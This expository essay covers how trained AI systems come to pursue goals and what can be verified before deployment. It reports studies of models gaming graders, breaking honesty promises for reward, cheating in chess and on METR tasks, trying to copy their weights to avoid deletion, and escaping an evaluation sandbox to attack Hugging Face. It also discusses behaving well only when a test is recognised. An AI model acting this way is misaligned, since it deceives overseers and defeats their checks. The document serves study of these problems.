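Several motives can earn the same reward, so reward alone doesn't determine which one a network learns. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to learn substitute goals that use simpler features than the intended goal or that offer more frequent feedback. Collecting keys is an example of the second kind, since an agent comes across a key before it can open a chest. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for having descendants and produced people who care more about food and love. Knowledge from earlier training may also matter. A new network in a maze has no concept of reward, but a language model has been trained on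 text about reward and grading before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit of working out what the grader will accept.

The behavioral selection model is more useful for listing a network's possible motives than for choosing between them. Applied to CoinRun, it would have produced both "go to the coin" and "go right". To find out which motive a network has, someone has to test it in a situation where those motives lead to different actions.

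### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) built such a situation for language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what earns reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. They changed the model's beliefs by training it further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. Telling the model what the grader rewards would not work well, because a capable model may recognise the test and give the answer it thinks the evaluators want.

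Researchers trained two copies of each model, one on text in which the grader preferred a certain coding style and users preferred the alternative, and the other on text with those preferences swapped. If both copies then write code in the style the grader supposedly prefers, the model is trying to satisfy the grader. The two parties' preferences must conflict because, in early trials with only one party, models inferred that everybody else shared its preference, so a change of style could have been an attempt to please anyone. The researchers checked the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time.

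They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. Over the run, the models increasingly sided with the grader across 14 coding tests. Pairings without the grader stayed flat or changed comparatively little. In another test, the model could finish a task only by breaking a promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewards completing the task | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewards honesty |
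|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 early in training and by about 68 late in training. Both sets of documents also reduced promise-breaking in the early version to well below its usual rate, probably because they drew attention to honesty. The results cover only coding environments.

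This is evidence against a strong reading of Turner's argument, in which training leaves only habits unrelated to reward. It does not show that the model is a reward optimizer by his definition, because none of these tests offered it reward without a completed task. The test also does not distinguish a model that pursues approval for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means to something else. The behavioral selection model fits the results better. If guessing what the grader will score highly increases reward in many environments, reinforcement learning should strengthen that habit as training continues, and in this run it apparently did.

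Other experiments reproduce the boat race with language models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports on four sizes of Qwen2.5 in small grid worlds. Each world with a faulty reward had a visible reward, which training raised, and a hidden one that measured safe behaviour. The researchers also tested the models before any reinforcement learning, and concluded that training on the visible reward had produced the gap between the two scores.

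### Lessons that spread

Training can also change behaviour in situations that resemble none of the training tasks. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate 1,073 short dialogues in which a user asks for something harmless, such as a poem or a simple function, and mentions how they will judge it. The assistant's reply does well on that measure but does the task badly. For example, if the user plans to check for short sentences, the reply has short sentences but is otherwise poor. The researchers filtered out anything harmful or dishonest and trained several models to imitate the rest.

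The models then exploited new scoring methods. They chose less knowledgeable graders and, when asked to write their own reward function, wrote one that returned the maximum. GPT-4.1 tried to cheat in 94 per cent of chess games, although nothing in its training involved chess. It also misbehaved in ways unrelated to scoring, such as writing fantasies about a dictatorship, encouraging a user to poison her husband and trying to copy its weights to avoid deletion. The models generally gave misaligned answers less often than models trained on insecure code, which Owain Evans described to Filan, but they tried to copy their weights more often.

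Someone reading this training code would see a loop that makes the model's text more like the examples, which contain no dictatorships. Selection could explain the result. Several patterns in the network could produce a short-sentenced, useless answer, and training may have strengthened one of them, a general readiness to behave badly, which would affect every other situation in which it operates. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. When Taylor and colleagues trained on the coding examples alone, the unrelated misbehaviour did not appear, so the variety of the tasks seems to matter. They also used simple tasks and imitation instead of reinforcement learning, which limits what we can infer about a real training run.

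### Looking for the goal inside the network

A reader can find the blue robot's world model and evaluator by name. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for something comparable in GPT-OSS-20B, a language model with public weights. The model was given a text map of a grid with walls and had to reach a goal square one move at a time.

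The agent looked goal-directed from its behaviour alone. On the smallest grids 97 per cent of its moves were optimal, and on the largest 79 per cent. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. The prompt gave it no reason to do this. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games.

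They then trained small networks, called probes, to read the model's internal activity. The probes could reconstruct a blurred map, with the agent and the goal usually within two squares of their true positions. They could also partly recover the agent's plans. Just before the agent moved, a probe predicted the next move correctly 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

The maps may explain some of the agent's mistakes. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58 per cent would have been right on the reconstructed one, which suggests that the agent was pursuing the goal with a poor world model. However, two of the four possible moves are often equally good in an open grid, so some wrong moves would be right even on an unrelated map by chance. Overall, the agent's moves also matched the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one. When the researchers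 altered the model's internal activity, its choice of moves changed only if they altered every layer at once. They regard whether the maps causally affect the moves as an open question.

### When the objective is a sentence in the prompt

Developers of language-model agents usually state the goal in a system prompt, which is text at the start of the history. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested how well agents stick to such a goal. Each agent managed a simulated share portfolio with an instruction to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. It then received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal but never ordered it to switch. The drift score is the share of the budget that goes to stocks suited to the original goal in a run without pressure, minus the share in the run with pressure. A fall from 80 to 60 per cent gives a score of 0.2.

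All four models drifted. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the prompt only stated the profit goal, and from 0.25 to 0.37 with the emissions goal. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case, whereas an `argmin` minimises its objective without such emphasis. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) in the hardest setting.

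Newer models drift less, but *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) shows that they can continue another model's drift. Under the original kind of pressure, every model tested except the old GPT-4o-mini showed practically no drift in 30 steps. The researchers then gave the other models the history of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted. Several, including Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the tests. The history is an input to the network, like the instructions, and it soon becomes much longer than them.

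In another test, the researchers had a model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, though the version of Claude that reasons before acting usually switched. Editing the goal in a prompt is therefore less reliable than editing `count_blue`, which changes what the searching robot shoots on its next pass.

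The direction of drift depends on what the model has already learned. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents readily abandoned instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but resisted pressure to abandon security or privacy. Violations tended to become more common as a session went on, so an agent that obeys an instruction at first may later violate it. The study covers three models and three pairs of values, all related to safety, and offers little explanation of why the agents drift.

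### Cheating in current systems

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by its "time horizon". This is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) could not settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

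| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

All the estimates come from the same set of runs. The highest is more than twenty times the lowest because it counts a passing score as success, while the lowest counts a run only if the model did the task within the rules. Anyone judging the boat in the lagoon would face the same choice. METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate is not a fixed property of the network.

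A model that cheats often may have learned particular tricks that used to earn reward, or it may work out each time what the scorer will accept. We can't tell which from the rate of cheating alone. The second would make its behaviour harder to predict, because the model could do things that never occurred in training.

An incident the following month looks more like the second possibility. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Some of what the agents believed about the scorer was wrong, and they were responding to checks that its code did not contain. Even someone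 who had read that code could therefore have mispredicted what the agents would do.

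## What can be proved or tested before deployment

No tool can correctly determine, for every program, whether its main loop will ever raise the value it was written to lower. But developers only need answers about the programs they plan to release, and they can often get those before release.

### Rice's theorem

In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can decide for all programs whether they have a given non-trivial property of behaviour. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. Examples are "ever fires the laser" and "ever raises the blue count in a simulated room". The theorem does not cover "contains a minus sign", which is a property of a program's text rather than its behaviour.

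The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a program will eventually stop on a given input. Suppose a function `halts(p, i)` always answered this correctly for program *p* and input *i*. Someone could then write a program G that reads a program's text, uses `halts` to check whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, G would stop exactly when it does not stop, which is a contradiction, so `halts` cannot exist.

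Now suppose someone claims to have a function `ever_fires` that is right about every program. Take any program *p* and input *i*, and build this:

```
q:
    run(p, i)         # with p's own laser commands switched off
    fire_laser()
```

The program *q* fires only if *p* stops, so `ever_fires(q)` would solve the halting problem and therefore cannot exist either. The same argument works for other properties of a program's behaviour. Once *p* has stopped, *q* acts like some program that has the property. If a program that runs forever and does nothing already has the property, the argument uses the opposite property instead.

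### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it does not show that any particular program is unpredictable. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and finishes. Likewise, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

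Some short programs are hard to certify as safe, though. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes one that searches the even numbers for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem, is true. It passed every test from ten steps to a million, but nobody can currently certify it. Programs like this seem to be rare unless someone builds them on purpose. Pérez-Acle concluded from simulations, which included 2.2 million random programs, that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical".

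The wording of a requirement also affects what anyone can establish. The table applies Pérez-Acle's results to a robot that takes requests.

| Requirement | Can watching the robot confirm every violation? | Can a checker confirm every program that complies? |
|---|---|---|
| Never fires at the window | Yes | No |
| Eventually answers every request | No | No |
| Does not fire at the window in the first *T* steps | Yes | Yes, but it may need about *T* steps |

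A time limit makes the question decidable because the checker can run the program until the limit. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always correct must spend about that long on some programs. Checking the program of a robot that will run for a year could therefore take about a year, which may be too long to be useful.

Using an AI system to search for failures does not remove the limit. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, consider a loop in which a trained model proposes attacks and a reliable checker tries each one. If an attack works, the program is certainly unsafe. But a loop that stops after a set number of failed attempts and reports that no attack exists will be wrong about infinitely many programs, however good the model is. A better model is still worth using because it finds more attacks.

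A checker that refuses every program it has no proof for can avoid certifying bad programs, but it will also refuse some good ones. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) proves that any fixed checker of this kind has a complexity level above which it cannot certify compliant cases. Hasan therefore favours proofs for individual cases, which developers could supply with each program.

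### Claims that AI is unpredictable in principle

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) claims that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system smarter than any person, even if they know its goals. His proof generalises the argument that anyone who could predict Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue. Likewise, a person who could predict all the smarter system's decisions would be as smart as that system, which is impossible by definition.

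At most, this shows that a person will fail to predict some of the system's decisions, but not which ones or how many. Even a beginner can predict a grandmaster's next move when only one move is legal. Yampolskiy accepts that people can predict some outcomes and can predict actions better than chance, but he concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible. That does not follow, because safety may require only that certain actions never happen. We can know that the robot will not issue a command missing from its list without knowing which blue cell it will shoot.

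Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) base their argument in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* on computability rather than intelligence. They replace the laser shot in the construction above with an action that harms people, and so prove that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will do harm. They then assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program on any input, and conclude that no procedure can contain it.

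CSER objects to that last step. It argues that a person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program but has reasons for choosing which calculations to do, and that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues had already argued that formal verification works only for restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligent machine would take in the state of the world. CSER is right that the theorem leaves room for proofs about a particular system. But the assumption that an AI can run arbitrary programs is plausible for current agents, since the ones that attacked Hugging Face could write and run new programs.

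The impossibility also depends on what "contain" means. Alfonseca and colleagues require a control that allows harmless programs to run and stops all others. A control that may also stop harmless programs is easy to build, since it could stop everything. Pérez-Acle proposes a more useful compromise, a gatekeeper with a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. It may admit or refuse any other program. Alfonseca and colleagues say that approximate solutions could make the error rate arbitrarily small, though not zero. In the 2016 preprint of *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, they noted that people run billions of programs without formal guarantees and are confident in them for practical purposes, but doubted that this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence.

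### When only the behaviour is visible

Developers may be unable to predict what a system will do in new conditions, even if they know that it pursues the right goal and always chooses the best action by its own forecasts. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much an observer can infer in this case from the system's decisions and their results in training, without seeing its world model.

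An agent is "grounded" in an environment if the probabilities it assigns to the outcomes of each decision there match the true ones. It is "weakly predictable" in a new setting if the observer can rule out at least one decision because it is worse than some alternative under every world model that fits the data. It is "strongly predictable" if the observer can rule out every decision but one. Utility runs from 0 to 1.

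Their first theorem covers a new setting in which someone fixes a variable *Z* at the value *z*. Suppose the agent is in situation *c* and is considering decision *d*. Three quantities from the training data matter:

- *p*<sub>d</sub>, the probability that *Z* equals *z* when the agent chooses *d*
- *q*<sub>d</sub>, the probability that *Z* equals *z* and the situation is *c*
- *m*<sub>d</sub>, the average utility when both are true

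From these, the observer calculates

low(*d*) = *q*<sub>d</sub>*m*<sub>d</sub> / (*q*<sub>d</sub> + 1 − *p*<sub>d</sub>)

high(*d*) = (*q*<sub>d</sub>*m*<sub>d</sub> + 1 − *p*<sub>d</sub>) / (*q*<sub>d</sub> + 1 − *p*<sub>d</sub>).

The agent is weakly predictable if and only if there are two decisions, *d* and *d\**, for which low(*d*) is greater than high(*d\**). It will then not choose *d\**.

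If there is no situation to take into account, *q*<sub>d</sub> equals *p*<sub>d</sub> and both denominators are 1. Fixing *Z* at *z* changes nothing in cases where it already had that value, so the training results still apply to them. For the remaining 1 − *p*<sub>d</sub> of cases, we cannot tell from the data what would happen with *Z* at *z*. The low figure is the result if the decision fails in all of these cases, and the high figure is the result if it always succeeds.

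Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. The variable *Z* describes blood pressure and equals 1 for 40 per cent of the training patients. Treatment A works for half of these patients and B works for all of them. Doctors then want to use the AI for people who take a second drug that fixes *Z* at 1. The table shows the share of patients each treatment would help under two world models that fit all the training data.

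| Setting | Treatment A | Treatment B | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, both models | 0.4 | 0.6 | B |
| *Z* fixed at 1, first model | 0.2 | 0.8 | B |
| *Z* fixed at 1, second model | 0.8 | 0.4 | A |

The two models make the same predictions for the 40 per cent of patients whose *Z* was already 1, but different predictions about how the others would respond to the treatments if the second drug changed their blood pressure. The AI never had to choose for such patients in training, so we cannot tell from its record which model it has.

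The theorem gives the worst case for each treatment. B's figure ranges from 0.4 to 1, and A's ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. B's worst case is the second model, where its advantage over A is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. A's worst case is more extreme than the first model, and its advantage over B there is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Both advantages are negative, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

More varied training data can narrow the range. If *Z* had been 1 for a share *p* of patients, with the same success rates among them, the worst case for B would be

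*p* − (0.5*p* + 1 − *p*) = 1.5*p* − 1.

This is positive when *p* is above two-thirds, so the observer could then be sure that the AI will choose B. Bellot and colleagues prove that the range also tends to narrow if the agent is grounded in several environments, such as one where experimenters have already fixed some of the variables. Knowing which variables share hidden causes can also help.

Weaker assumptions widen it. If the AI's forecasts may differ from the true probabilities by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance, the two worst cases fall to about −0.55 and −0.88. If the AI pursues its own measure of health, which is positive at least 90 per cent of the time when the real one is, the guaranteed limits are −0.64 and −0.82.

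Access to the world model would eliminate the range, because one could then calculate the expected utility of each treatment with *Z* = 1 and see which was higher. For the blue robot, this means reading `forecast`. For a trained network, probes might recover part of the model, but the grid-world study found that a readable map does not necessarily explain the agent's moves.

### AIXI with an unlucky prior

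AIXI, the theoretical agent from the delusion-box argument, shows that a fully specified choice rule may predict almost nothing by itself. After a history *h*, it takes the action *a* that maximises its expected future reward,

*V*<sub>ξ</sub>(*h*, *a*), where ξ = Σ *w*<sub>ν</sub> · ν.

Each ν is a computable environment, and *w*<sub>ν</sub> is its prior weight, which AIXI assigns before seeing anything. Every weight must be above zero. Environments with shorter descriptions usually get more weight, but the length of a description depends on the programming language. When the task is only to predict a sequence, changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no such guarantee.

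"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" takes any computable policy π and defines an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, it gets zero reward forever, an outcome the paper calls "hell". The paper calls a prior "dogmatic" if it gives this environment a very high weight and the rest to an ordinary mixture of environments.

Suppose π tells the blue robot always to wait, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose also that the prior weights the punishing environment and its other part in the ratio 1 to ε, with ε at 0.1. The punishing environment then has a weight of 1/1.1, or about 91 per cent. Firing can earn something only in the other 9 per cent, so its expected reward is at most about 0.09. If the robot expects an average reward of 0.2 from waiting, it will wait, even if firing would actually earn 1.

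Experience will not correct this. Both parts of the prior make the same predictions while the robot waits, so their weights stay the same however long it waits. The robot will depart from π only if the expected reward from waiting falls close to zero. Leike and Hutter prove that, for any computable policy, however bad, some prior makes AIXI perform almost exactly as well as that policy in every environment.

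An "indifference prior" makes every policy optimal for an agent that cares only about a fixed number of steps, so the agent's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior that stops AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI, from taking any action.

One objection is that nobody would choose such priors. Leike and Hutter agree that the indifference prior is unnatural, but there is no accepted definition of a natural one. Another response is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the true one. The robot would eventually fire and discover that nothing bad happens. But if some action did lead to permanent disaster, an agent that explored widely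 enough would eventually try it too.

### What a formal proof can certify

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a stated requirement. CSER mentions an operating system whose implementation researchers have proved correct, and Alfonseca and colleagues mention train scheduling.

If a program has few possible inputs, a computer can check all of them. A picture of sixteen cells, each blue or not, has 65,536 versions. With seventeen possible actions for each version, a full check requires about 1.1 million forecasts, which an ordinary computer can make in very little time. A picture of 400 cells has more than 10<sup>120</sup> versions, too many to check one by one, so a proof has to cover many cases at once.

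Here is such a proof for the searching robot. It relies on three assumptions about the room:

1. The picture shows each blue object as one blue cell and shows nothing else as blue.
2. A shot at a blue cell removes that object, and no shot adds blue.
3. Nothing else adds blue.

Suppose *b* ≥ 1 blue objects remain. The forecast is *b* − 1 for a shot at a blue cell and *b* for every other action. The program therefore shoots a blue cell, and by the assumptions *b* − 1 blue objects remain. When none remain, no action can add any. After *k* passes the count is *b* − *k*, or zero if *k* is larger than *b*. With sixteen cells, the room is free of blue after at most sixteen passes.

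The proof is correct, but it applies only to rooms that meet all three assumptions. The hologram breaks the first two, and the leaking pipe breaks the third. Kang and Kim make the same distinction for systems that learn from data. A computer can check that a conclusion follows from the recorded data, but whether the data represent the world correctly is a different kind of question. They think a proof of safety moves the remaining risk elsewhere instead of removing it.

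Programmers can have the robot check some assumptions while it runs. One added line could compare the number of blue cells forecast for the last action with the number in the next picture, and stop the program if they differ. In the hologram room, the robot would stop after one wasted shot. If the owner replaces each destroyed object with two new ones, the robot would stop when it saw four blue cells instead of the expected two, but the room would already have one more blue object than at the start. The check would miss a covered lens if the robot had forecast an empty picture.

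Developers may be unable to prove much about a trained network's choices, but they can prove things about the code around it. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, suggest a filter that checks each output and replaces any it rejects with an approved default. For example, if there is a window behind cell 9, a filter that changes "fire at cell 9" to "wait" will stop every such shot, whatever the network has learned.

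This guarantee is only as good as the filter's rule, which someone has to write. A filter that judges each command separately can also miss harm that comes from a sequence of commands. For example, two shots might each be harmless alone but together bring down a shelf.

Melo and colleagues note that an ordinary network always finishes its calculation, because it performs a fixed number of operations. But an agent loop that calls the network repeatedly may never finish. Limiting the number of passes makes questions about the loop's behaviour decidable, though answering them may still take far too long.

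### The checks in order and a verdict

An assessor can save work by checking the parts of a loop in a fixed order. The table shows these checks for the searching blue robot with the simple forecast.

| Check | Result for the robot | Why it matters for the later checks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule or search | Search, with a forecast for every action | With a fixed rule, the assessor predicts from the rule and can ignore forecasts |
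| Direction | Takes the lowest count | With a reversed sign, better forecasts make the result worse |
| What the value refers to | Blue cells in a forecast picture | If an action can change the picture alone, a stronger search may find it |
| Quality of the search | Compares all seventeen actions one step ahead, but is wrong about holograms | Tests of how people respond mean little if the robot cannot hit its targets |
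| Response of the surroundings | Not in the forecast | If people respond, results from a single pass do not predict a long run |
| Trained parts | None | Where there are some, tests have to replace reading |

The assessor should note any trained function as soon as it appears, because it affects how to do the other checks. If `forecast` were a network, for example, the assessor could still read the direction from the code but would have to test the forecasts.

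For this robot, an assessor could defend the following verdict:

If the computer runs the code as written, the program is guaranteed to issue only the seventeen commands on its list, none of which edits the program, and never to choose an action when another on the list has a lower forecast count. It will remove all blue objects within sixteen passes if the picture is accurate, every shot at a blue cell removes the object, and nothing else adds blue. If someone adds two blue objects for each one it destroys, the count will rise and the program will keep firing. It is unknown what stands behind each cell, whether a shot could damage the computer, and how people who use the room will react to the robot.

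This verdict shows whether the robot could raise the number of blue objects and describes a situation in which it would. Each assumption is specific enough to check by visiting the room. The claim "The robot is safe under normal conditions" would be harder to defend, because it doesn't specify whether a leaking pipe is normal.

If a trained network chose the shots, the assessor could guarantee much less. The assessor could still guarantee the list of commands, provided the code rejects anything else, and could add a filter and a limit on the number of passes. Only tests could support the claim about removing all blue objects.

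### What passed tests leave unknown

Tests support a claim about deployment only if they resemble deployment. Suppose the robot passes 300 independent trials in rooms drawn at random from those where it will work. If its failure rate were 1 per cent, it would have only about a 5 per cent chance of passing them all, so a higher rate is unlikely. But a robot that fails once in 10,000 runs would have a 97 per cent chance of passing all 300 trials, and it would fail about ten times over 100,000 runs in use.

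The calculation no longer applies if the rooms in use differ from the test rooms. Bellot and colleagues prove that if an agent learns that part of its environment has changed, and an observer does not know how, the observer cannot rule out any decision, however much of the agent's earlier behaviour they have seen. Information about the new setting may help. In one version of the medical example, the AI moves to older patients, and the observer knows that 90 per cent of them have *Z* at 1. The worst case for treatment B is then no lower than −0.55, compared with −1 when the change is unknown, but the observer still cannot rule out either treatment.

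Attackers can also create conditions that the tests did not include. According to Kang and Kim, OpenAI had tested and validated the isolated environment from which its agents reached Hugging Face. The agents got out by combining several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

If the system can recognise a test, even a perfect copy of the deployed task may not help. Suppose a program behaves well whenever it detects a test, but mistakes a share *s* of tests for real use. In those it fails with probability *f*, as it would in deployment. The chance that it passes *n* tests is

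(1 − *sf*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If a program passes every test it recognises as a test, but fails to recognise 2 per cent of tests (*s*) and fails half of those (*f*), it has a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 tests. Passing all 300 would normally be evidence against a failure rate above 1 per cent in use, but here it is evidence only against a rate above 50 per cent. If the program recognises every test, it always passes, so more tests of the same kind add no information about what it will do in use.

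In a handwritten loop, an assessor can look for code that makes the choice depend on signs of a test, such as the name of the room. In a trained network there may be no such line. Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from recordings of real use, but they would still need to estimate *s* to calculate how much evidence of safety a pass provides. They cannot estimate it from the number of passes, because a safe program and an unsafe one that recognises every test would both pass all 300.
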